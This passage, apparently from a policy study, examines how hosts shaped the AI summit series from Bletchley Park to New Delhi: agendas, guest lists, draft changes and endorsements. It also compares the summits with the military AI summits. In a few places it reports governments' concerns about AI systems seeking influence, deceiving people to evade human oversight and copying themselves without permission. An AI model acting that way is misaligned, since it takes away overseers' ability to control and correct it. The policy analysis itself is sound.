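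A government can change within a year of a summit. Joe Biden agreed to the G20's Rio promises in November 2024, two months before Donald Trump took office, and the United States scored 27 percent on them, the lowest of any member. Its average for the G20's first decade was 74 percent. On the G7's Kananaskis promises, which Trump's government had agreed to, it scored 73 percent. The two groups and their promises differ, but the contrast suggests that many promises depend on the leader who made them.

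Keeping promises on a subject also does not guarantee that it stays on the agenda. The G7's energy promises were among its best kept from 1983 to 2013, with a score of 84 percent, but van Nieuwstadt and Goheen note that the Kananaskis documents left out clean energy.

A goal can last in summit texts while some governments fail to carry it out. At Brisbane in 2014, G20 leaders set a goal of narrowing the gap between men's and women's participation in the workforce. The goal stayed in the texts through ten changes of host, and at Rio in 2024 leaders promised to carry out a roadmap "towards and beyond" it. Their compliance with that promise was only 60 percent, and several governments, including Argentina, China and France, scored −1.

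Researchers could learn more about whether promises last by grading them again after five or ten years. This will be difficult for the latest ones, which G20 leaders made in Johannesburg in 2025, because according to the G20 Research Group, very few of them require governments to report on what they have done.

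## The United Kingdom and the first AI Safety Summit in 2023

The British government announced on 7 June 2023 that it would hold the first global summit on AI safety. Less than five months later, 28 countries and the EU endorsed a declaration at Bletchley Park. Because there was no earlier summit to follow, Britain had to set the guest list, the agenda and the rules. The government published most of its summit papers, and one of the organisers has described the preparations. Journalists also obtained an early draft of the declaration, which shows some of what Britain gave up to get agreement.

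### Why Britain offered to host

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that in 2018 a House of Lords committee suggested holding an AI summit in London by the end of 2019. The committee was interested in the ethical use of AI, and thought many of the hopes and fears about the technology were "out of kilter with reality". The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made ministers worry more about extreme risks. A British summit in 2019 would probably have discussed bias and data protection, so the subject chosen in 2023 depended as much on the timing as on the host.

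The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the summit during a visit to Washington. In the press release *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, the UK government cited dozens of experts who had warned the week before that AI could endanger humanity much as pandemics or nuclear weapons do. It also argued that Britain was a good choice of host because its AI industry ranked third in the world and employed 50,000 people, and because leaving the EU let the country act faster. Two weeks before the announcement, Sunak had met the heads of three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (UK government, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*, 2023).

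Sunak hoped for a global AI regulator based in Britain and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, according to ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023). A few days later he was due to tell technology leaders that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of AI regulation (Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023)). Neither the regulator nor the research centre appears in the declaration or the chair's summary.

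Sunak also had domestic reasons. His party was far behind in the polls with an election due by January 2025, and an analyst quoted by GZERO Media (2023) said he needed the summit to project success. Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, gave a more flattering account in *Matt Clifford*, Schneider's interview with him for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Clifford said Sunak believed there was little time to act and that Britain was small and nimble enough to do what other AI powers could not. Both accounts can be true. Britain still wanted American support first, and BNN Bloomberg (2023) took Sunak's request for President Biden's backing as a sign that Britain was the junior partner.

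### Narrowing the subject

In June the government said the summit would consider "the risks of AI, including frontier systems". By 4 September it had narrowed this to risks that the most powerful systems create or make much worse, and published five aims (UK government):

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need for action
- a process for continuing international collaboration
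- measures that individual organisations should take
- areas for joint research, including how to test what models can do
- a demonstration of how safe development would let people use AI for good

Later that month officials set out the summit's scope in an introductory paper, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). The summit would concentrate on two kinds of risk from frontier AI: misuse, such as a model helping someone carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack, and loss of control, in which advanced systems act against human values and intentions. Officials left bias, misinformation and mass automation to national governments and to bodies already working on these issues, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe.

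A week before the meeting, the government published a discussion paper on what frontier AI could do and what risks it posed. Officials said the paper was meant to inform the summit and was not government policy (UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023)). It still gave delegates a common set of facts that the host had chosen, and few guests had material of their own to challenge it. Clifford said he was surprised by how few countries had thought about how AI would change them. The first day's roundtables began with misuse of frontier AI (UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023)).

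The clearest sign of the host's influence is that the declaration used the UK's definition of frontier AI almost word for word. The definition covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This wording may have made agreement easier, because governments did not have to settle on a list of models or a threshold of computing power.

### The guest list

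Officials capped the meeting at around 100 people, although the chair's summary later counted about 150. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 27 other governments, 7 international organisations, 40 companies and industry bodies, and 46 academic and civil society organisations as confirmed guests. The governments included those of Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. New Zealand was on the list but did not endorse the declaration until a year later. Chile was an original endorser but was not on the list.

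The decision to invite China was contentious. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) reported that Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, criticised the invitation. Sunak replied that any serious AI strategy required at least trying to engage the leading AI powers. Clifford told Schneider that the government had made the decision early, and that he and his colleagues were "pushing on an open door" when they went to Beijing. Chinese researchers there listed much the same risks as Western researchers, including AI systems that copy themselves.

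Clifford also thought the timing was lucky, because American export controls on advanced chips had made China feel behind in 2023, so talking about limits suited it. He was unsure that Beijing would have agreed even to the declaration a few months later, when Chinese companies were more confident. This is an organiser's guess about a hypothetical later summit, but it fits the theory that a state's willingness to sign depends on how it would fare without an agreed text.

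China had a smaller role on the second day of the summit. Sunak chaired a meeting of what Britain called "like-minded" governments, and the official list of participants omitted China. China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, did not appear in the handshakes or the group photograph. The Chinese science ministry later said that Wu had attended the meeting, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). Britain would not explain the omission. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said beforehand that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions. Reuters offered two other possible reasons, that China did not back the agreement on testing AI models and that Wu was junior to the other participants.

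The United Kingdom had two guest lists, one for a broad text and one for a stronger text. Leaving China off the second list had little downside in 2023, because Chinese models lagged well behind. Henshall reported that ChatGPT sometimes did better than the leading Chinese chatbot even in Chinese.

Of the 40 industry guests, 20 were headquartered in the United States (UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023)). Eight of the ten companies that joined the leaders on the second day were American.

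The 46 places for academics and civil society went mostly to universities and research institutes. The list includes a few organisations that campaign on the present harms of AI, such as the Algorithmic Justice League, and several that work on catastrophic risk, such as the Centre for AI Safety. It includes no trade union, children's rights group or environmental group. Stephanie Hare had complained about these gaps in RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, and thought the official events held before the summit could not make up for them.

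There were 24 such events, including workshops with the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute. The UK government's summary, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), records that participants raised concerns about deepfakes, job losses, fraud, discrimination and autonomous weapons. Outsiders could voice their concerns, but the events gave them no say in the text.

### A text written before the delegates arrived

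Britain sent participants a draft declaration dated 16 October. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quoted parts of it and reported that officials aimed to settle the final wording by 25 October, a week before the summit. Countries endorsed the declaration on the summit's first day, so most of the bargaining must have happened while drafts went back and forth between capitals.

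The leak of Britain's draft did no visible damage, whereas the leak of Denmark's draft caused an uproar at the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit. Britain had circulated its text to the governments it had invited, and no other government had a right to take part.

The quoted passages can be set beside the final version.

| Draft of 16 October | Declaration of 1 November |
|---|---|
| AI "must be" human-centric, safe, trustworthy and responsible | AI "should be" all of these |
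| "The most significant of these risks arise from" misuse or issues of control | "Substantial risks may arise from" misuse or issues of control |
| AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | Issues of control "relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Catastrophic harm could come from "the most dangerous capabilities" | It could come from "the most significant capabilities" |
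| "Potentially dangerous" frontier AI | "Potentially harmful" AI systems |

Every change makes the text milder. The word "dangerous" is gone, as is the description of AI systems seeking influence for themselves. But Sunak kept the warning he reportedly wanted most, that AI could cause "catastrophic" harm, and the order of ideas stayed the same. The comparison covers only the passages that journalists quoted, and nobody has published who asked for which change. Still, it suggests that the host kept its subject but lost some of its emphasis, which is broadly consistent with the first prediction about first summits.

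### Reading the declaration

The host's priorities are concentrated in the middle of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They include the passage on frontier AI, the special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and the "particularly strong responsibility" of companies that build the most powerful systems. A sentence in favour of "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation also sounds British. Ritchie and colleagues trace "pro-innovation" to British government policy papers from 2021 onwards.

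Other passages look like concessions, or at least like insurance against objections:

- **Development.** The countries welcomed policies that help developing countries build up their AI capacity, and mentioned the digital divide and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.
- **Existing international work.** Some version of the phrase "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives" appears five times, which reassured governments that had invested in the OECD, the G7 or the UN that Britain was not replacing them.
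- **National rules.** The countries twice allowed for "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". One of these passages accepts that governments may sort AI risks into categories, which is how the EU's AI Act works. Milligan and Deutsch reported that the European Commission wanted any agreed approach to fit its own legislation.
- **Present harms.** A paragraph placed before the one on frontier AI lists fairness, privacy, bias and transparency, and calls them all "critically important".

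Without the intermediate drafts, it is impossible to tell how much of this Britain wrote into its first version to save time. The draft already praised AI's uses in health, education and clean energy, so Britain probably wrote the passages on opportunity itself.

The Bletchley Declaration commits the countries to very little. Its verbs include "affirm", "recognise", "welcome", "note" and "encourage", and the strongest, "resolve", appears four times. The countries resolved to work together, to intensify and sustain their cooperation on frontier risks, to support a network of scientific research, and to keep up a global dialogue. None of these comes with a sum of money, a deadline or a named body. The closest the text comes to a date is that the countries look forward to "meeting again in 2024".

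The Bletchley Declaration uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, including in a promise to understand the risks of frontier AI and "as appropriate act" on them. The researchers who tracked the nuclear summits refused to grade communiqués because they contained phrases like these. The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* dismissed the outcome as a "jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes". Clifford said the organisers had always expected the global part of the summit to be "thin", and that its purpose was to get some shared language in writing while China was willing.

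### What Britain put in other texts

Clifford contrasted the global layer with a "thick" one among Western countries. The thick layer rests on *Safety Testing* (2023), a two-page statement that the UK government issued as chair on the summit's second day. The statement lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders test frontier models, before and after release, for capabilities that threaten national security or public safety.

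The statement was far more specific than the declaration, but its wording is still cautious. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest" in testing, and "will plan to" collaborate and share results. It does not oblige companies to hand over models. According to the chair's summary, published the same day, the companies had "agreed" to support independent testing of their next models. TIME later wrote that nine companies had agreed to share access; the statement lists ten, but counts Google and Google DeepMind separately. The promise seems stronger in the chair's summary than in the text the participants discussed, and stronger still in TIME's account.

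UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which needed nobody's consent, also carried ideas that could hardly have survived consensus. Among the "more ambitious policies" for later summits were these:

- turning companies' voluntary promises into law
- presuming that a model is dangerous until its developer proves it safe
- letting governments test models while companies are still training them
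- requiring an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure

Britain attributed some ideas to "multiple participants" or wrote that "it was suggested", without naming anyone. This put the ideas on the record without consequences for their backers, but a later host could not tell how much support any of them had.

Before the summit, Britain proposed a yearly scientific review of AI safety research, with each participating country naming an expert. The summit's declaration does not mention the proposal. Britain instead commissioned the report itself, chose the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it, and recorded in the chair's summary that every country present welcomed the plan. The report was to cover only frontier AI and make no policy recommendations (UK government), which made it easier for countries to support.

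### The critics and the organisers' reply

Criticism of the summit's scope began weeks beforehand, when the introductory paper came out (Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*). Wendy Hall and Trisha Ray argued that conversations about AI since ChatGPT had shifted sharply towards existential risk, partly under the influence of American technology companies, at the expense of misinformation, copyright and threats to democracy. They added that distant and "nebulous" risks may be easier for 27 countries to unite around than "fractious" present ones (Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*). If so, the summit's framing excluded some subjects but also made the declaration easier to agree on.

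In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, recalled that governments had focused on preparing for a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came and neglected the ordinary software flaws that let criminals steal data on an industrial scale. He feared that hype about extinction could have a similar effect. He still judged the summit a success overall, though he thought it "more a conference than a summit".

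The second complaint was about who counted as an expert. A group of civil society organisations objected to treating a narrow section of the AI industry as the main authority on AI's risks, because this would concentrate power further and lead to unsuitable rules (AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*). Several signatories, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, objected despite being invited to the summit. Sunak's interview with Elon Musk on Musk's own social network after the summit did not help his case. Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* questioned whether Downing Street needed to let Musk shape so much of the framing.

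The organisers answered that other bodies were already dealing with the wider harms, and that a small meeting should not duplicate their work. Clifford said that limiting numbers was not meant to "pull up the drawbridge" but to make sure that companies building potentially dangerous systems faced proper scrutiny (UKTN, 2023). Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) make this case most fully in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, drawing on a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits. They argue that no other forum is devoted to the most capable AI systems, and that a broader agenda would pull the series into disputes such as how to regulate social media.

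This is a reasonable defence of the choice of subject, though the gap was a little smaller than it sounds. The G7 had published a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI the same week, but the summit also included China, India and Brazil, which are not G7 members.

The summit's narrow subject is a weaker defence of its guest list. It does not explain why non-government guests had a month's notice or less, as Hall and Ray found, when a British visa took three weeks on average. People from poorer countries who also had to find travel money were the most likely to miss out. The narrow subject also does not explain the balance of companies and campaigners, since people who study how AI systems fail in practice would have had plenty to say about testing them.

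The official record included some of the critics' concerns. In the chair's summary, Britain reported that participants wanted present harms tackled with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks. Britain also said its new AI Safety Institute would study bias and misinformation as well as loss of control.

### What other governments did with the occasion

Guests can also use the audience that a host gathers, and the United States did so most effectively. On 30 October, two days before the summit, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that was far more detailed than anything Britain was proposing. Vice-President Kamala Harris then gave a speech in London about AI's short-term risks, and the American government announced an AI safety institute about a week after Britain had announced one. Some attendees thought Harris had upstaged Sunak (Gulf Times' *AI summit a start but global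 deal a distant hope*). Sunak told reporters that an American institute working closely with the British one was "what we wanted to achieve".

Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, said, "I came here to sell our AI Act." Wu said in his speech that every nation has the right to develop and use AI, a remark that Henshall's sources read as a reference to American chip controls. He also defended the open release of AI models. The Chinese delegation asked for developing countries to have a larger role in governing AI (Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023)), a popular request that required no concessions from China.

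### Britain's doing, and what was already under way

Some of what governments announced at Bletchley Park would have happened without it.

| Result | What existed before | What the summit added |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Broader AI principles from the OECD and others | A text on frontier AI that both the US and China endorsed |
| Scientific report | A British proposal | Support from every country present |
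| British AI Safety Institute | A taskforce with £100 million, set up earlier in 2023 | A new name, a wider role and a launch date |
| Testing by governments | Access deals between Britain and several developers, made in June | More companies, and nine other countries and the EU |
| Biden's executive order and the G7 code | Work already under way in Washington and the G7 | At most a deadline |
| American AI safety institute | Federal work on AI risk standards | An occasion to announce it, and perhaps a reason to create it |

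The declaration and the report are the outcomes most clearly due to the host. Nobody else was trying to get the United States and China to endorse a text on frontier AI in 2023, and nobody else had offered to pay for the report. The summit is probably also why seven companies published their safety policies on 27 October, five days before it began.

The summit's role in creating the American institute is the hardest to determine. Martin thought Britain deserved credit for pushing a superpower to act, and described the summit as a "forcing function" for American policy. The timing and the institute's resemblance to its British counterpart support that view. But the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency, was already writing standards for AI risk, and the United States may have planned a testing body anyway and announced it that week to get the most attention. The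 summit probably affected when the United States acted and what it called the result more than whether it acted at all.

Britain also found hosts for later summits, which is not guaranteed after a first one. It had wanted follow-up meetings every six months. South Korea agreed to co-host a smaller virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host the next in-person summit a year after Britain's. Neither had to keep the focus on AI safety. The declaration's only guidance for them is a passing reference to "future international AI Safety Summits".

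## How later hosts changed the AI summits

The three hosts that followed Britain dropped the word "safety" from the summit's title. South Korea held the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, France the AI Action Summit in February 2025 and India the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. These hosts also changed the themes, the guests and the kind of text they asked other governments to endorse.

*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) contains the full Seoul texts. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the Paris statement, and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the New Delhi declaration, each with its list of endorsers.

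| | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | South Korea and the UK | France, with India as co-chair | India |
| Themes | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance | Skills, access, trust, energy efficiency, science, sharing AI resources, growth |
| Countries taking part | About 28 | More than 100 | About 118 |
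| Main text | Leaders' declaration and a longer ministers' statement | One statement | One declaration |
| Endorsed by | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund for farming in poor countries |
| Bletchley signatories missing | Brazil, China and Ireland (ministers' statement) | Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the UK and the US | Nigeria and Türkiye |
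| Frontier AI | Named, with a list of severe risks | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Earlier summits | "Building on" Bletchley | Praises Bletchley and Seoul, "notes" the promises made there | Not mentioned |

Unlike climate conferences, the AI summits do not need consensus. The host publishes a text with a list of endorsers, so a government that dislikes the wording can decline to endorse it but cannot block it. Governments can also join late. India first counted 88 endorsers, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), and its final list had 92.

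The text from each later summit includes something specific to its host. The Seoul ministers encouraged "low-power AI chips", a product South Korean companies would like to sell. The Paris statement opens by referring to the Paris Pact for People and the Planet, a financing initiative President Emmanuel Macron launched in 2023. The New Delhi declaration quotes the Sanskrit motto India used for its G20 presidency.

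### Seoul keeps safety and adds to it

Britain eased the handover to Seoul by staying on as co-host. The two governments had billed the event as a "mini summit". Rishi Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, chaired a video meeting of leaders on the first day, and ministers met in person in Seoul on the second, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024) by CSIS, a research institute in Washington. Henry de Zoete, who had led the British work on Bletchley, co-led Britain's negotiations for Seoul.

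According to The Asia Business Daily, Yoon wanted to "expand the scope of discussion to innovation and inclusivity" and argued that AI's risks and opportunities had to be balanced. The Korea Times (2024) presented these goals as the main difference from the British summit and reported that Samsung's chairman had promised the company's support for them. South Korea sells chips, phones and household electronics, so it probably had more to gain from wide use of AI than from a meeting about the dangers of a few mostly American models.

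Critics complained that the extra topics diluted what had made Bletchley unusual. CSIS thought this had some merit, but it is hard to see any dilution in the ministers' statement from the second summit, which has six paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity. The ministers recognised that severe risks could come from models that help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons. Their statement also has the most specific language on loss of control in the series, covering models with a "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. Britain's leaked draft for Bletchley had contained a similar warning about AI systems that seek influence, but it did not appear in the final text.

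The ministers also planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and aimed to have proposals ready before the summit in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* led with this plan and mentioned innovation and inclusivity lower down. Each co-host could therefore present the summit in terms of its own priorities.

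China took part in the ministers' talks but did not sign their statement, The Independent reported. In the five-state example, a host can get a stricter text once the least enthusiastic state is off the list, and the Seoul statement fits that pattern. But nobody has published the drafts, and Brazil and Ireland did not sign either, which suggests that some governments had more ordinary reasons for not signing. CSIS and Velasco and colleagues both say that Seoul used the same guest list as Bletchley, but the lists cannot have been exactly the same, because Mexico signed in Seoul and had not been on the British list.

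### Paris makes safety a small part of the programme

French officials told CSIS around the time of the Seoul summit that safety would be only one of five topics at the Paris summit. Macron had recently spoken of an AI "battle" over talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance. Safety ultimately did not get its own theme and was discussed mostly under "trust in AI".

Macron used the summit to attract investment, announcing €109 billion in private funding for French AI infrastructure the day before it opened. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* describes the event as partly an attempt to reposition Europe as a leading developer of AI. France is also home to Mistral, which publishes many of its models for anyone to use, and the Paris signatories said they would focus on "open AI models".

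The statement's six priorities are access, openness and ethics, innovation without market concentration, the future of work, sustainability, and international cooperation. Signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's use of energy and recognised the need for a network of bodies to study AI's effects on jobs. They also launched a platform for AI in the public interest. They wrote almost nothing on frontier risks. They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety but only "noted" the voluntary promises made there. The only AI risks they committed to keep addressing were those to "information integrity". They did not mention the thresholds that ministers had planned to propose by then.

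The Seoul leaders wrote that they looked forward to meeting next in France. The Paris signatories listed several coming events, including a summit in Kigali and the World AI Conference, but did not name the next summit in the series.

As at Bletchley, the negotiations ended before the summit opened. EU member states had approved the endorsement by the evening of 6 February, four days before the opening, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). The next day officials recirculated the text with a "minor update in the title", which appears in the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Donald Trump had taken office on 20 January, so his administration had less than three weeks to influence the wording.

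### The American and British refusals

The Law Gazette noted that the United States gave no official reasons for refusing to sign. However, Alliance News' *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* (2025) cited reports that American officials had raised concerns about the wording, which was said to include "sustainable and inclusive AI".

Vice-President JD Vance's speech in Paris fills in some of the rest. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," he told the audience, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He was there to talk about "AI opportunity". He made four points:

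- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard".
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
- AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and nobody would turn American AI into a tool of censorship.
- AI should create jobs for American workers.

Vance also attacked the EU's rules on online content and what he called "policing so-called misinformation". Several passages in the statement conflict with this position. The signatories promised to keep addressing risks to information integrity, wanted to avoid market concentration in an industry that American companies lead, and endorsed a UN dialogue on AI governance. None of these passages obliged the United States to do anything. It seems to have refused to sign because it did not want to endorse the framing.

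The disagreement with France was narrower than it looked on the day. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported Macron as saying "we need these rules for AI to move forward", but in his closing speech he also favoured cutting red tape. Vance had left by then, according to DW.

Britain did not sign because, a spokesperson said, the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", although Britain agreed with much of it. The spokesperson added that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, including on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Five months later, in July 2025, Twycross (2025), a minister answering a question from the House of Lords, repeated this explanation almost word for word.

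Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the text the British government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade association, welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact thought Britain was risking the credibility it had earned at Bletchley.

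Security concerns may partly explain why Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, which does not mention national security. Days later, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. But a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which covers security in one general paragraph and does not mention global governance. If these gaps were reason enough to refuse in Paris, they should have been reason enough in New Delhi. Britain more likely endorsed the New Delhi declaration because the United States signed it, or because the text was so mild that refusing it would have been pointless.

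France could issue its statement without the signatures of the UK and the US. It kept its wording and gained China's endorsement, but lost the support of the US, where most of the leading AI developers are based. The highest press count of signatories was 61, in Computer Weekly's *UK and US refuse to sign inclusive AI statement*, while the Canadian copy of the statement lists 60.

### New Delhi gets nearly everyone to sign

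India's list of endorsers includes the United States, China, Britain, both Russia and Ukraine, and both Iran and Israel. About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), so roughly three-quarters of them endorsed the declaration.

The declaration's terms explain a lot of this. It contains the word "voluntary" ten times in about two pages. The governments "take note" of an initiative six times, using the phrase that delegates in Copenhagen used in 2009 to avoid adopting the Accord. The initiatives include a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses that others can copy, a network of scientific institutions and two playbooks, one on training workers and one on AI infrastructure. No government promised to join, pay for or follow any of them.

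The words "safety", "risk" and "frontier" do not appear. The remaining parts of the 2023 agenda are under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", where governments recognised the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. They also recognised a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared store of technical tools and tests.

India's reasons for this agenda appear in the text, where the governments described affordable access to computing and models as "critical to enabling all countries to develop, adopt and deploy AI". Few developing countries will build a frontier model, and most worry more about paying for AI than about restraining it. India had already co-chaired the Paris summit, where signatories listed reducing digital divides as their first priority, so there was some continuity between the two hosts on this subject.

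Safety remained a minor part of the summit. In November 2025 the Indian IT ministry gave official status to a closed-door event in New Delhi called "Science, Safety and Society", which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) organised with two Indian research institutes. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good'* reported that a separate set of voluntary commitments at the summit included one on testing AI systems in under-represented languages. Such testing is useful, but it checks whether a system serves its users well, whereas the tests Britain had in mind in 2023 were for dangerous abilities.

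Guests had little chance to add anything at the summit itself. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February, contains nearly the same text as the final declaration, with a blank for the number of countries. It was marked "revised", so earlier versions could show whether India or its guests had removed the subjects missing by then.

### What explains the shift away from safety

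The hosts' own interests are the explanation that best fits the timing of these changes. South Korea widened the agenda while Joe Biden was still president and Sunak was still co-chairing, and French officials had reduced safety to one topic of five by May 2024, eight months before Trump returned to office. Each new agenda also matched something the host wanted, whether industry in South Korea, investment in France or access in India. This fits the third prediction about first summits, since nothing obliged a host to start from the last text. Seoul is a partial exception, as the previous host was still helping to write the draft there.

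The change of government in Washington came too late to cause any of that, but it probably affected what happened next. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* points out that American policy reversed while China's stayed much the same. Under Biden, the United States endorsed the Bletchley text and sponsored a UN resolution on AI. Under Trump, it refused the Paris statement and then endorsed a New Delhi declaration that left out the words "inclusive" and "sustainable" and any mention of human rights, the UN or market concentration. India may have left these out to get the American signature. That is a guess without earlier drafts to compare, though the omissions would otherwise be an odd coincidence.

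A longer guest list could also have weakened the texts, since each extra government is one more that may object to a strong sentence. The number of endorsing countries rose from 28 at Bletchley to 58 in Paris and 90 in New Delhi, while the commitments got vaguer. But South Korea added its new themes without enlarging the list, so the subject began to change before the list grew. A host with a long list can also write more than one text. Britain had a broad declaration and a sharper statement for a smaller group, and the Seoul hosts had a short text for leaders and a detailed one for ministers. France could have offered a second text on frontier risks to the 22 Bletchley signatories who endorsed its statement, since they had all accepted that language at Bletchley.

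The main evidence that industry pressure changed the summits is that industry approved of the results. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, called Vance's speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from safety. But praise in March is weak evidence of what caused a decision in February, and weaker still for one that French officials had made the previous spring. Sixteen AI organisations had also signed their own safety commitments in Seoul. Companies may have had more influence through the hosts' desire for their investment than through direct lobbying over the texts, but this influence would be hard to distinguish from the hosts' own interests.

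Finally, governments may have changed their minds about what mattered. Critics of Bletchley had asked for more attention to AI's present harms, and the Paris summit addressed jobs, energy use and market power. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the shift away from "AI safety", though the summit disappointed them overall. New Delhi fits this explanation badly. If governments had come to care more about present harms, one would expect the declaration to mention bias, privacy or discrimination, but it mentions none of them. Ministers from 27 countries had also acknowledged the severe risks of frontier AI in May 2024, and the models have become much more capable since.

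The hosts' interests probably explain most of the change in the summits' subject, and American policy probably explains some of the change in wording after January 2025. It is unclear whether more like-minded hosts would have kept safety at the centre, and whether the large powers would then have stayed.

### The military AI summits as a comparison

The civil AI summits leave out military uses of AI, according to a note on the Paris statement in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Those uses have a separate series of summits, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which met in The Hague in February 2023, Seoul in September 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. South Korea co-hosted the Dutch summit and the Netherlands co-hosted the Korean one, and all the hosts kept the same subject and title.

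The summit texts became more specific each time. In The Hague, governments issued a short call to action. In Seoul, they agreed in a non-binding declaration that humans, not AI, should make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons (Fortune, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons*, 2024). The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the first meeting as creating shared understanding and the second as moving "more towards action", according to Computing's *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons*. In A Coruña, governments considered a list of principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons.

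As the texts became more specific, support fell. About 60 countries endorsed each of the first two, but only 35 of the some 85 countries present endorsed the third. The table combines both series of summits and counts the ministers' statement for the civil summit in Seoul.

| Summit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague (military), February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
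| Seoul, May 2024 | Endorsed | Did not |
| Seoul (military), September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not |
| Paris, February 2025 | Did not | Endorsed |
| A Coruña (military), February 2026 | Did not | Did not |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |

The American position changes with the presidency in both series, which supports the view that France's wording does not fully explain the American shift. China's position does not follow American politics. China declined both Seoul texts of 2024, which were more specific than anything it had endorsed in 2023. Britain signed in A Coruña without the United States, so it does not always follow the American position.

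The comparison also suggests that the civil series might have lost support if its hosts had kept to the original subject. The military hosts kept to theirs and ended with fewer signatures, and neither of the two leading AI powers signed. India changed the subject, and both powers signed. But governments guard their armed forces more closely than their AI industries, and there have been only three military meetings, so the military record shows a possible risk rather than a likely outcome.

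### Proposals to limit the host's discretion

Velasco and colleagues proposed a remedy shortly before the Paris summit. De Zoete is one of the lead authors, and the long list of contributors includes Yoshua Bengio, researchers in Beijing and a member of Google DeepMind's policy staff, though being listed does not imply agreement with every recommendation. They argued that the summit series should keep its focus on advanced AI, and that it had so far followed each host's national priorities. Their main proposals were these:

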